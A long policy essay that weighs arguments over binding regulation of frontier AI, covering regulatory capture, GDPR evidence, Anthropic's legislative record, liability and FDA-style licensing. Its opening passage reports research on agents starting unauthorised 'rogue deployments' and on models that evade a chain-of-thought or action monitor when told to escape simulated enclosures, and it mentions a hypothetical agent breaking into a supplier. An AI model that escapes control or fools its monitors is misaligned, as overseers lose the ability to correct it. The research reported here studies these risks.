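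Agents might also escape their developers' control altogether. METR studied this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without permission), but not a robust one.

Oversight has become harder since then. Developers often use one model to monitor another, and the monitor reads the agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in December that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that newer models solve more hard problems without visible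 reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. When testers told them to escape from weak simulated enclosures, they more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment measured their ability to escape, not their inclination.

A company's assurance that it would catch a misbehaving model therefore deserves less trust than it did a year ago. But a regulator would depend on the same monitors, and a law cannot make developers use a method that nobody has invented. It could, however, forbid them to let a model work unsupervised until someone can monitor it reliably. Companies are unlikely to keep a promise like that for long, because they would have to give up using their best product.

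### Investors who favour rules

Some technology investors also want legal limits. Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, support them most strongly. Vinod Khosla and Reid Hoffman take some of the risks seriously, but their support for binding law is much weaker.

| Investor | Supports | Opposes | Owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | A six-month pause in 2023, California's SB 1047 in 2024 and Amodei's call to slow down in 2026 | A Californian law on disclosing training data, which his company xAI challenged in court | A large stake in SpaceX, which builds frontier AI and rents data centres to Anthropic |
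| Jaan Tallinn | The same pause in 2023, imposed by governments if companies would not agree to it | An unchecked race to train larger models | A stake in Anthropic, whose first large funding round he led in 2021 |
| Vinod Khosla | Keeping the most capable models closed, for reasons of national security | SB 1047 | A stake in OpenAI, which his firm backed in 2019 |
| Reid Hoffman | Gradual release of models, with corrections as problems appear | Broad precautionary limits imposed before harm appears | Investments through the venture firm Greylock, and a founder's interest in Inflection AI |

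SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, would have made developers of the largest models liable for failing to take reasonable care against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Khosla opposed the bill despite his strong concerns about AI. Hoffman praised Pope Leo's questions about AI but has not committed to the pope's answer.

Musk's record is the hardest to interpret. He launched xAI within months of asking others to pause, and SpaceX was increasing its spending on AI when he endorsed Amodei's essay. A slowdown would give him time to catch up with the leaders, but it could also reduce Anthropic's need for his data centres. Self-interest explains Tallinn's position less well, because he asked governments to halt the work of a company he partly owned.

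### Whether existing liability law is enough

People harmed by an AI model can already sue under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. This requires no new agency, and courts can judge harm that has already happened without having to predict it. For moderate harms, this may be enough. Larkspur's supplier can show that the agent broke in and claim the cost of repairs, and that prospect gives Larkspur a reason to build a better test environment. If liability raised a developer's share of a $100 billion loss from a fifth to a half, the $50 million test would be worth exactly what it costs.

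Lawsuits work badly for the largest harms because no company can pay more than it has. Larkspur's owners would lose $8 billion in either a $10 billion disaster or a $100 billion one, so they have no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Victims would also struggle to prove their case. Criminals who attack a hospital seldom reveal which model they used, the developer holds the records, and its lawyers can argue that the criminals caused the harm.

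Legislators could require developers to buy insurance, and insurers would then demand tests. Or they could impose strict liability, under which victims do not have to show that the developer was careless. Both would be new binding laws, so anyone who supports either accepts that existing law falls short and is arguing about which regulation to add.

### Whether legislators know enough

Palihapitiya's objection that companies will outwit a less knowledgeable regulator has some support from government specialists. UK AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. It adds that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to work with the industry to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI needs the companies' cooperation to test their models,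 so it has a reason to avoid threatening them. Even so, after three years of testing, it does not present a finished rulebook that Parliament could enact.

Tests written into a statute would also become outdated. According to rud.is, by August 2026 Anthropic's models did so well on the company's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests were no longer informative. A law that named those tests would now require companies to run them as a formality.

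Legislators can require developers to report escapes, admit inspectors and justify the release of a model, and leave the choice of tests and other technical details to specialists, much as they do with aircraft. Developers' knowledge is also limited. Anthropic's staff, for example, could not agree on how much of their faster progress came from AI. Given this uncertainty, a legislature should write flexible rules, but it has little reason to leave the decision to developers alone.

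### Resilience as an alternative to control

Other critics doubt that controlling models should be the main defence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society needs defences that work even when an attacker has one, such as hospitals that can treat patients when their computers are down. They call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks.

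The position grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species. In their newer essay, they see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers written by frontier agents. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with this result and does not show that AI can take over research altogether.

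Kapoor and colleagues want a "broad portfolio of defenses" and do not reject regulation. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticize people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Compared with Amodei, they would put less of the effort into restraining models and more into preparing for models that somebody has failed to restrain.

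That is sensible for open-weight models, which no regulator can recall. But organisations also have too little incentive to become resilient. A water company that installs manual controls pays for them itself, while most of the benefit goes to the households that would otherwise lose their water in a failure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. If utilities neglect safety for the same reasons developers do, they will need binding rules of their own.

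Defenders also need to know what threats they face. Larkspur's supplier might have kept the agent out if it had known how similar agents had escaped from other laboratories, but only the developers had that information. Some developers would share it voluntarily, as Anthropic did in July. A legal duty to report escapes would also apply to developers that preferred to keep them secret.

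## The argument that regulation protects the largest companies

Gurley, Andreessen and Sacks argue that rules on frontier AI would burden small companies most, and that some large companies want the rules for that reason. They say that the cost of complying with a rule is largely fixed, so it takes a bigger share of a small firm's revenue, and that established companies shape the rules. As a result, they argue, fewer newcomers enter the market.

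### Stigler's theory of regulation

The argument goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who claimed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, and that officials design and run it primarily for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them rare. The article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses the phrase. Stigler thought an industry had usually wanted its regulator from the start, which is a stronger claim than the phrase suggests, since a captured agency begins by restraining an industry and only later serves it.

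Stigler asked why an industry would want rules from the government rather than money. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He answered that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. An industry with enough political power therefore tries to control who may enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities, had not let any new major airline start since 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate licences while the number of licensed carriers fell.

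Some rules protect both the public and an industry. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and heavy trucks do damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, and only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A truck damages the road equally in both cases, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railways. An AI law can be checked the same way, by asking whether its details are based on the danger or on protecting companies from competition.

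Later economists have softened the theory. According to an essay on ProMarket, published by a research centre named after Stigler, he "overclaims" with the words "as a rule". *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. The FDA, for example, makes companies prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which an established drug maker can afford far more easily than a small one. On this view, capture is one drawback of regulation that lawmakers have to weigh against the benefits.

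### Baptists, bootleggers and Silicon Valley

Most of Stigler's examples concern prices and market entry. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how businesses can also profit from rules with a moral purpose. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold illegal liquor when the stores were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched the bootleggers. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the idea a "crude theory" but noted that economists and legal scholars had applied it to subjects ranging from antitrust to the North American trade agreement.

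Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. He also included among the bootleggers many of the researchers and campaigners who are paid to warn about AI. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but he wrote that the same banks had since become much larger.

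Peltzman agrees that Dodd-Frank's costs drove many smaller banks out of business. But the number of American commercial banks had already fallen from more than 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 6,500 in 2010, as banks merged and states dropped limits on branches. The act may have sped up this decline.

Gurley made the case from experience in a September 2023 talk called "2,851 Miles", the distance he gave between Silicon Valley and Washington. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, reports that Gurley quoted Stigler and had the audience shout, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" His firm had backed Tropos Networks, whose equipment would have let cities offer free wi-fi downtown. He said hundreds of mayors were interested, but Verizon and Comcast pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect themselves, and other states followed. He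 also discussed Sam Altman, who had just urged senators to regulate AI. Gurley believed the leading AI companies were spreading a negative message about open-source models because they knew those models were their biggest threat.

The Tropos story is good evidence that incumbents can get a law passed against a competitor. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, because free wi-fi posed no safety risk. Gurley's closing line credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. Steve Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, admired Gurley but thought this was bad advice for a start-up entering a regulated market.

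### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

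The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is hard to defend. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, had already written the stricter SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked him to narrow that bill, and even after he did, Amodei told Governor Newsom only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The podcast hosts returned to the subject in May 2026, in the discussion StationLM transcribed. Gurley said he had never seen a company that led its field speak so negatively about its own product. He had two explanations and did not know which frightened him more. The first was that Anthropic wanted regulation, which he thought it was close to getting. The second, which he reached after a month of reading about the company, was the "Dr. Frankenstein theory" that some of its staff believe they are creating a being superior to humans.

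The two explanations conflict, because people who think they are creating a god are not cynically inventing its dangers. Sacks asked why such people would also pursue regulatory capture. Palihapitiya answered with game theory, saying that a company that gets three or four rivals into a room, under an overseer it can outwit, can set the rules and dominate the others. Sacks then gave a fairer account of Anthropic's motives. He said its founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, and that they may sincerely believe they care most about it. But he argued that a company that calls itself safe and its rivals reckless will tend to gain control of the industry, whatever its intentions.

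Sacks's version is the strongest because it doesn't require proof of bad faith. It still requires Anthropic to gain from public fear, and that fear also costs the company money. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that another investor, Gavin Baker, complained on the podcast in August that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centres. Anthropic needs data centres as much as anyone. It also lost almost three weeks of sales of its newest models because of the export controls in June.

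### What $5 million means to companies of different sizes

Suppose a law requires every developer to write a safety framework, hire an evaluator and keep staff on call to report incidents, and that complying costs $5 million a year. That is 25% of revenue for a company with $20 million in revenue, and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the smaller company would avoid this cost.

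| Company | Annual revenue | Share of revenue spent on compliance | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up | $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| Larkspur | $800 million | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| A large laboratory | $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption removes the start-up's burden and gives it a small cost advantage over the other two. It doesn't help Larkspur, which is large enough for the law to cover but has to compete with much larger companies. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. At that rate, the share of revenue Larkspur spends on compliance would be about 80 times Anthropic's. If regulation protects the leaders from any competitors, those are more likely to be companies of Larkspur's size than start-ups.

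Even for Larkspur, 0.6 per cent of revenue is unlikely to decide whether it survives, because it spends far more on chips and electricity. Amodei told his critics in August that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. For a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on research, the $5 million is half of one per cent of that spending, and the main difficulty is raising the $1 billion.

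Delay is more dangerous to small companies than paperwork. Sacks warned in August that an agency for AI, which he called a "DMV for AI" after the state offices that issue American driving licences, would create long queues of models waiting for approval. Anthropic could keep selling its older models while it waited, but a company with only one model would have nothing to sell. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would spare the smallest ones the delay as well, but a developer just above the threshold could run out of money while waiting.

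Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that the public is better off with those rules even if large chains find them easier to obey. The comparison works for regulation in general but is weaker for frontier AI, where Sacks counted five laboratories in May. Diners would hardly notice if a food code closed one restaurant in a hundred, but losing one of five laboratories would matter to every customer.

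The exemption also leaves a gap, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous on a small company's computers as on a large one's. Here the details of the law depend more on a company's size than on the danger its model poses, and they favour newcomers. This fits Stigler's finding that politics gives small firms more influence than markets do. For example, the government's first oil quotas let the smallest refineries import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

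### Evidence from the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It governs how organisations use personal data, applies to small companies as well as large ones, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. Because it came into force on a single day, economists could compare investment before and after.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European venture deals with American ones to measure how much worse European start-ups did after May 2018 than would be expected from what happened in the United States over the same months. The final study used two commercial databases of deals, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, and covered the first year of enforcement, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*.

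The first version of the paper later published as *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found about 18 per cent fewer deals. Later figures, which the research group Data Catalyst publicised through PR Newswire, showed a fall of 26.1 per cent in monthly deals and 33.8 per cent in the average sum raised per deal. Together, those falls would roughly halve the money raised. The published paper found the largest effects among companies that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers. It found much smaller effects after the EU adopted the law in April 2016, so investors seem to have reacted mainly when the rules began to apply.

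Opponents of the law have overstated these results. ITIF, a Washington think tank, claimed in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) that venture investment in these firms had fallen by more than half. The study measured a fall relative to the United States. This method would show a European loss if American investment rose by a fifth while European investment stayed level.

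In a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) used data from 2014 to 2019 and found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR and turned to companies closer to home. They partly made up for this by joining deals that European investors led. Because some money moved from one region to the other, comparing the two probably overstates Europe's loss. If an investor moves $10 million from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses $10 million, but the gap between the regions widens by $20 million.

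The research also has a link to an interested party, Data Catalyst. In a related paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman acknowledge that it supported two of them. In a press release, Data Catalyst presented the results as proof of the "unintended consequences" of restricting the flow of data, though it conceded that the long-run effects were unclear. The funding does not make the numbers wrong, and the study passed peer review, but more research by people without such ties would help.

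Venture investment is also only an indirect measure of competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied competition directly by tracking the outside companies that websites use for advertising, traffic measurement and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used about 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent, and Google's and Facebook's shares grew. By the end of 2018 the drop in supplier use and the rise in concentration had faded overall, though not among advertising companies.

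These studies support two of the investors' premises. The GDPR, which applied to companies of every size, seems to have hurt young ones most, and for some months it helped the largest. But the studies do not show that the largest companies shaped the law to get that result, since Google and Facebook had lobbied to weaken it. They also provide little evidence about the effects of a law with a high revenue threshold. The EU's AI Act resembles the GDPR more closely than SB 53 does, because its duties for the most capable models depend on computing power rather than revenue.

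### Anthropic's reply and its record on bills

Amodei (2025) answered Sacks's first attack a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

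The exemption is good evidence for him, although he slightly overstated it. A smaller company that trains a model above California's compute threshold is exempt from the heavier duties but must still report critical incidents. His point about customers is weaker, because most start-ups that buy Claude don't hope to replace it, and a company can want their business while still wanting fewer competitors.

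Anthropic's positions on particular measures make it possible to check the charge against more than its statements.

| Measure | Anthropic's position | Effect on smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Asked for a narrower bill, then gave the amended one lukewarm approval | Slight, since it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of them |
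| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | None directly |
| Its own transparency proposal (2025) | Suggested covering companies with about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Exempts most start-ups |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Supported | Lighter duties below $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Supported | Much as in California |
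| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Supported | Not part of Anthropic's published defence |
| Its own testing proposal (2026) | Wants a power to block unsafe models | Exempts developers below both $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending |

The thresholds in the 2025 proposal come from Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which asked start-ups for their views on where to set them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, would cover a developer only if it also trained models with more than 10^25 operations. The framework could reach some rich newcomers, because a laboratory with no product and $1 billion a year to spend on research would fall under the rules. In August Amodei said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors.

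A company that wanted regulation to protect it would probably ask for immunity from lawsuits and relief from stricter state laws. Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not give a company immunity, and that Congress should override state laws only narrowly and only with a federal regime at least as strong. OpenAI's proposal from the same month has different priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it covered preemption of state laws in far more detail than methods of measurement, definitions of thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. The suspicion that a company wants regulation for its own benefit fits OpenAI's proposal better than Anthropic's.

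The best remaining argument against Anthropic is that its framework would burden some rivals more than Anthropic itself. Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework, a document on each major new model and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic already publishes all three, so the rule would add little to its work, while a rival that had never written a risk report would have to build a team to do so. This would burden large laboratories and companies like Larkspur, though not start-ups. The framework also suggests licensing the outside evaluators. Stigler thought that occupations, as well as industries, use licences to keep newcomers out, and established evaluators could do the same.

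Open-weight models are a harder problem. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models". Yet in extreme cases Anthropic's framework would let an agency make developers restrict access to models they have already released. An open-weight developer could not obey such an order, and a large developer might decide that the risk of receiving one was too great to release its weights. Gurley's 2023 complaint therefore has some merit here, even if Anthropic did not intend to discourage open-weight releases.

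Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model, and the history of American aviation supports both sides. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly and what they charged, while the FAA checked that aircraft were safe. Starting in 1978, Congress ended the board's control of routes and fares but kept the FAA, and many new airlines entered the market. So strict safety rules can coexist with lively competition. But frontier laboratories are more like aircraft makers than airlines, and two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. This is mostly because designing a new jet costs so much, but certification also adds years and a great deal of money.

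### Whether blocking a rule can be capture

Stigler's theory is about industries that use government power for their own benefit, and a company can benefit from a rule that blocks other rules. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have used federal power to block AI laws in California and New York without replacing them. The Senate voted it down 99 to 1. In *New AI battle* (2025), Axios reports that Anthropic called the ban "too blunt" and asks whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles.

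Yandle's account fits this case too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another economist with long experience in government, applies it to deregulation and calls the pattern universal. In this version, the Baptists sincerely believe that rules would delay cures or weaken the country, and the bootleggers are companies and investors who would save money without them. Sacks may well hold such beliefs sincerely, but he also fit the description of a bootlegger because he had investments in AI.

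Blocking a rule does a different kind of harm from writing a bad one. Newcomers can enter as freely as before, so the investors can fairly say that they are not shutting anyone out, but outsiders such as Larkspur's supplier lose. Whether this counts as "capture" depends partly on the definition, but officials who drop a useful rule to please an industry fail the public, just as they would by writing a rule to protect that industry.

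So far, industry influence seems mostly to have weakened American AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which examined state and foreign measures up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. This supports the premise that incumbents shape the rules, but not the fear that they are using them to keep out newcomers, because a law that requires large companies to do roughly what they already do excludes very few competitors.

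Investors on both sides of the argument also have financial stakes in it. Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" after Sacks attacked the company, and Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman's firm, Greylock, had invested in it.

### Whether a selfish motive makes a rule bad

In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The company first resisted limits but later supported an international agreement, partly because it expected to profit from selling the substitutes. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.

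Andreessen partly accepts this point. After dividing his opponents into Baptists and bootleggers, he wrote that it was not enough to "impugn their motives" and that their arguments should be considered on their merits. Legislators can still use motives to decide which parts of a law to examine closely. If Anthropic helps to draft a testing law, someone with no stake in the company should check how the law defines a covered developer, who may act as an evaluator, and whether an open-weight developer could comply. Exemptions that investors help to draft need the same scrutiny.

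A legislator also has to decide how much competition to give up for safety. If a testing law drove one of five frontier laboratories out of business, customers would probably pay more, and the remaining four would have more power over them. That loss of competition could be worth accepting if the tests greatly reduced the chance of a disaster, but not if they barely reduced it, regardless of who proposed the law.

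## The argument that a regulator would gain too much power

David Sacks thinks that even if no company captured the regulator, honest officials with authority over AI models would gradually come to control what people read and think. He made this argument twice in the last week of May 2026, in a post on X and then on *All-In*.

In a post, David Sacks agreed with Pope Leo about human dignity, then asked what would stop governments with "sweeping power over AI development in the name of safety" from using it to "censor, surveil, and control citizens". He called this "the real alignment problem", according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Warns Against Big Government Control Over AI* (2026).

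On the podcast he described how Congress might set up an "FDA for AI" to keep dangerous models off the market, and how the agency might then stretch its definition of safety, as the "trust and safety" departments of social media companies did. Recall's *Anthropic's Digital God, Pope vs AI, Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026) lists psychological safety, microaggressions, disinformation and transphobia among the likely additions. Since people get more and more of their information from AI models, an agency that decides which answers are safe would also decide what people may learn.

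Sacks wants to prevent this by dispersing power, and he compared his approach to how the American founders divided power between the states and three branches of government. He wants AI labs to compete and people to run models on their own computers. According to Shortform's summary of the episode, he thinks the government should bring strong antitrust cases only if the market consolidates.

### The social media precedent

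Social media companies did widen what they treated as harmful. They had once concentrated on removing spam, child abuse images and terrorist propaganda, but by 2021 they were also removing claims about vaccines and elections. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, then dropped the rule as the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory became more respectable. In October 2020, Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called the block a mistake.

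Company employees made these decisions, and no American agency had legal power over the posts, but officials did apply pressure. Mark Zuckerberg told a House committee in August 2024 that the Biden administration had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook to remove material about COVID-19, including jokes, though he said the final decisions were Facebook's own. Two states and several users sued over such pressure in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2024 because they had not shown that officials caused the removal of their posts. It did not decide whether the pressure was legal.

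The precedent therefore differs from an FDA for AI, but the difference partly supports Sacks's argument. If officials could influence moderation through complaints alone, they would have more leverage over a company that needed their permission to sell its product. Broadcasting is a closer comparison, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues licences. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action over a remark by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Within hours ABC suspended Kimmel's show, which stayed off the air for several days. Carr attributed the suspension to the show's ratings. The law that created the FCC expressly forbids it to censor broadcasts.

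The Patriot Act of 2001 is another case of scope creep. It let the FBI demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court later accepted that the phone records of nearly every American were relevant, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked the order in 2013. This supports Sacks's argument better than the social media example does, because here government officials stretched a law about safety.

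But governments sometimes drop powers they have proposed. British ministers planned to make platforms deal with content that was "legal but harmful" to adults, and removed those duties in 2022, before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. Scope creep is common enough for legislators to plan for it, but a law that first covers pathogens will not necessarily expand to cover opinions.

### How the FDA has used its power

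An American drug company tests a new medicine on animals, asks the FDA for permission to try it on people, and usually runs three rounds of trials. The company then bears the burden of showing that the drug is safe and effective. Officials aim to decide within ten months of an initial check of the application, or six for a priority drug. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA never considered, so the agency controls a drug's release and advertising much more tightly than its use.

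The FDA has also tried to extend its reach. In 1996 it claimed authority over cigarettes, though Congress had never clearly granted it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in 2000, and Congress granted the authority in 2009. In 2012 a federal appeals court cited free speech in overturning the conviction of a salesman who had promoted a drug for an unapproved use. In 2013 the FDA told the DNA-testing company 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports until the company proved them accurate.

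In these cases, a product regulator restricted information, some of it true. All of it concerned health products, however, and the agency has not tried to police political opinion. An AI regulator would find that boundary harder to keep, because chatbots mostly produce language. To find out whether Larkspur's model would help someone make a pathogen, an official has to read its answers and decide which ones the model should refuse to give. A rule about pathogens is still easy to distinguish from a rule about microaggressions, but the same office could administer both.

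### Approving bad drugs and delaying good ones

A regulator that approves products can err by approving something harmful or by blocking or delaying something useful. Officials have more reason to fear the first error. In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey became a national hero for refusing to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it would have saved them, and their deaths rarely lead to hearings.

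After thalidomide, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and calculated that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. However, the FDA reviewed about 3,400 older medicines and eventually judged over 1,000 ineffective, so the rule kept out or removed more bad products than Peltzman's estimate implied.

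In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions with set deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the quicker approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. This suggests that hiring more reviewers is a safer way to speed up approvals than setting deadlines.

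In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. They calculated that this was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and for which the best figure was about 24 to 28 per cent. It was slightly too lenient for prostate cancer, for which the best figure was below 2 per cent.

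An AI agency that applied one standard to every model would make the same mistake. It could reasonably demand strong evidence that a model will not help design a pathogen, and much weaker evidence that it gives sound legal advice. AI calls for more caution than medicines in one respect, because a bad model can harm people who never used it, while a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. But AI models also go out of date much faster. By the end of a ten-month review, a frontier model would have fallen well behind its competitors, including some that anyone could download. Sacks is right that the FDA's timetable would suit AI badly, but an AI agency could copy the FDA's burden of proof and still decide within weeks.

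### Leo's guardians and Sacks's

Pope Leo also fears concentrated power, but he sees it in the companies that control data and computing. In an interview with Lawfare, Christopher Hale interpreted the encyclical as objecting more to centralised power than to technology.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied that Sacks had the solution "exactly backwards". Marcus wrote that private companies nobody elected can already censor and watch people, and that the government had punished companies for refusing to help with surveillance. He was apparently referring to Anthropic, which the Pentagon labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

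That episode supports Sacks's fear of the state but weakens his conclusion. The Pentagon acted without any AI agency, and so did the Commerce Department when it used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market in June. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarises critics who also point to his push for "ideologically neutral" models. In July 2025, while Sacks was the White House adviser on AI, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only such models, so somebody in the government now has to decide which answers are neutral. Sacks could reply that a customer may choose what it buys, but the federal government is a very large customer.

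Anyone who fears what officials might do with AI has reason to want limits on the powers officials already hold. Sacks's argument is only against creating a new agency, so it would not limit those existing powers.

### Competition and antitrust

Rude Vulture's *Venture Capitalists Are Unhappy With The Pope’s Anti AI Crusade* quotes Sacks as telling the podcast that five frontier laboratories were competing "very aggressively" and that "competition generates the best outcomes". Competition is a good defence against one-sided models. If Larkspur's chatbot refused to discuss immigration, its customers could use another. Competition protects privacy less well, because a government can demand records from five companies almost as easily as from one. It also does nothing for people, such as Larkspur's supplier, who are harmed by a model they never bought.

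The market may not stay competitive either. In the same episode the hosts discussed what would happen if Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year and a rival only threefold. If they started with equal revenue, after two years Anthropic's would have grown 100-fold and the rival's ninefold, giving Anthropic 92 per cent of their combined revenue. Companies rarely grow tenfold a year for long, but if one did, an antitrust authority might get little warning.

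Antitrust cases take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a remedy in September 2025, when the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 and lost in November 2025. American law also allows a company to gain a monopoly by offering a better product, and punishes only unfair methods of getting or keeping one. If Anthropic took 92 per cent of the market because customers preferred its models, the antitrust authorities might have no case.

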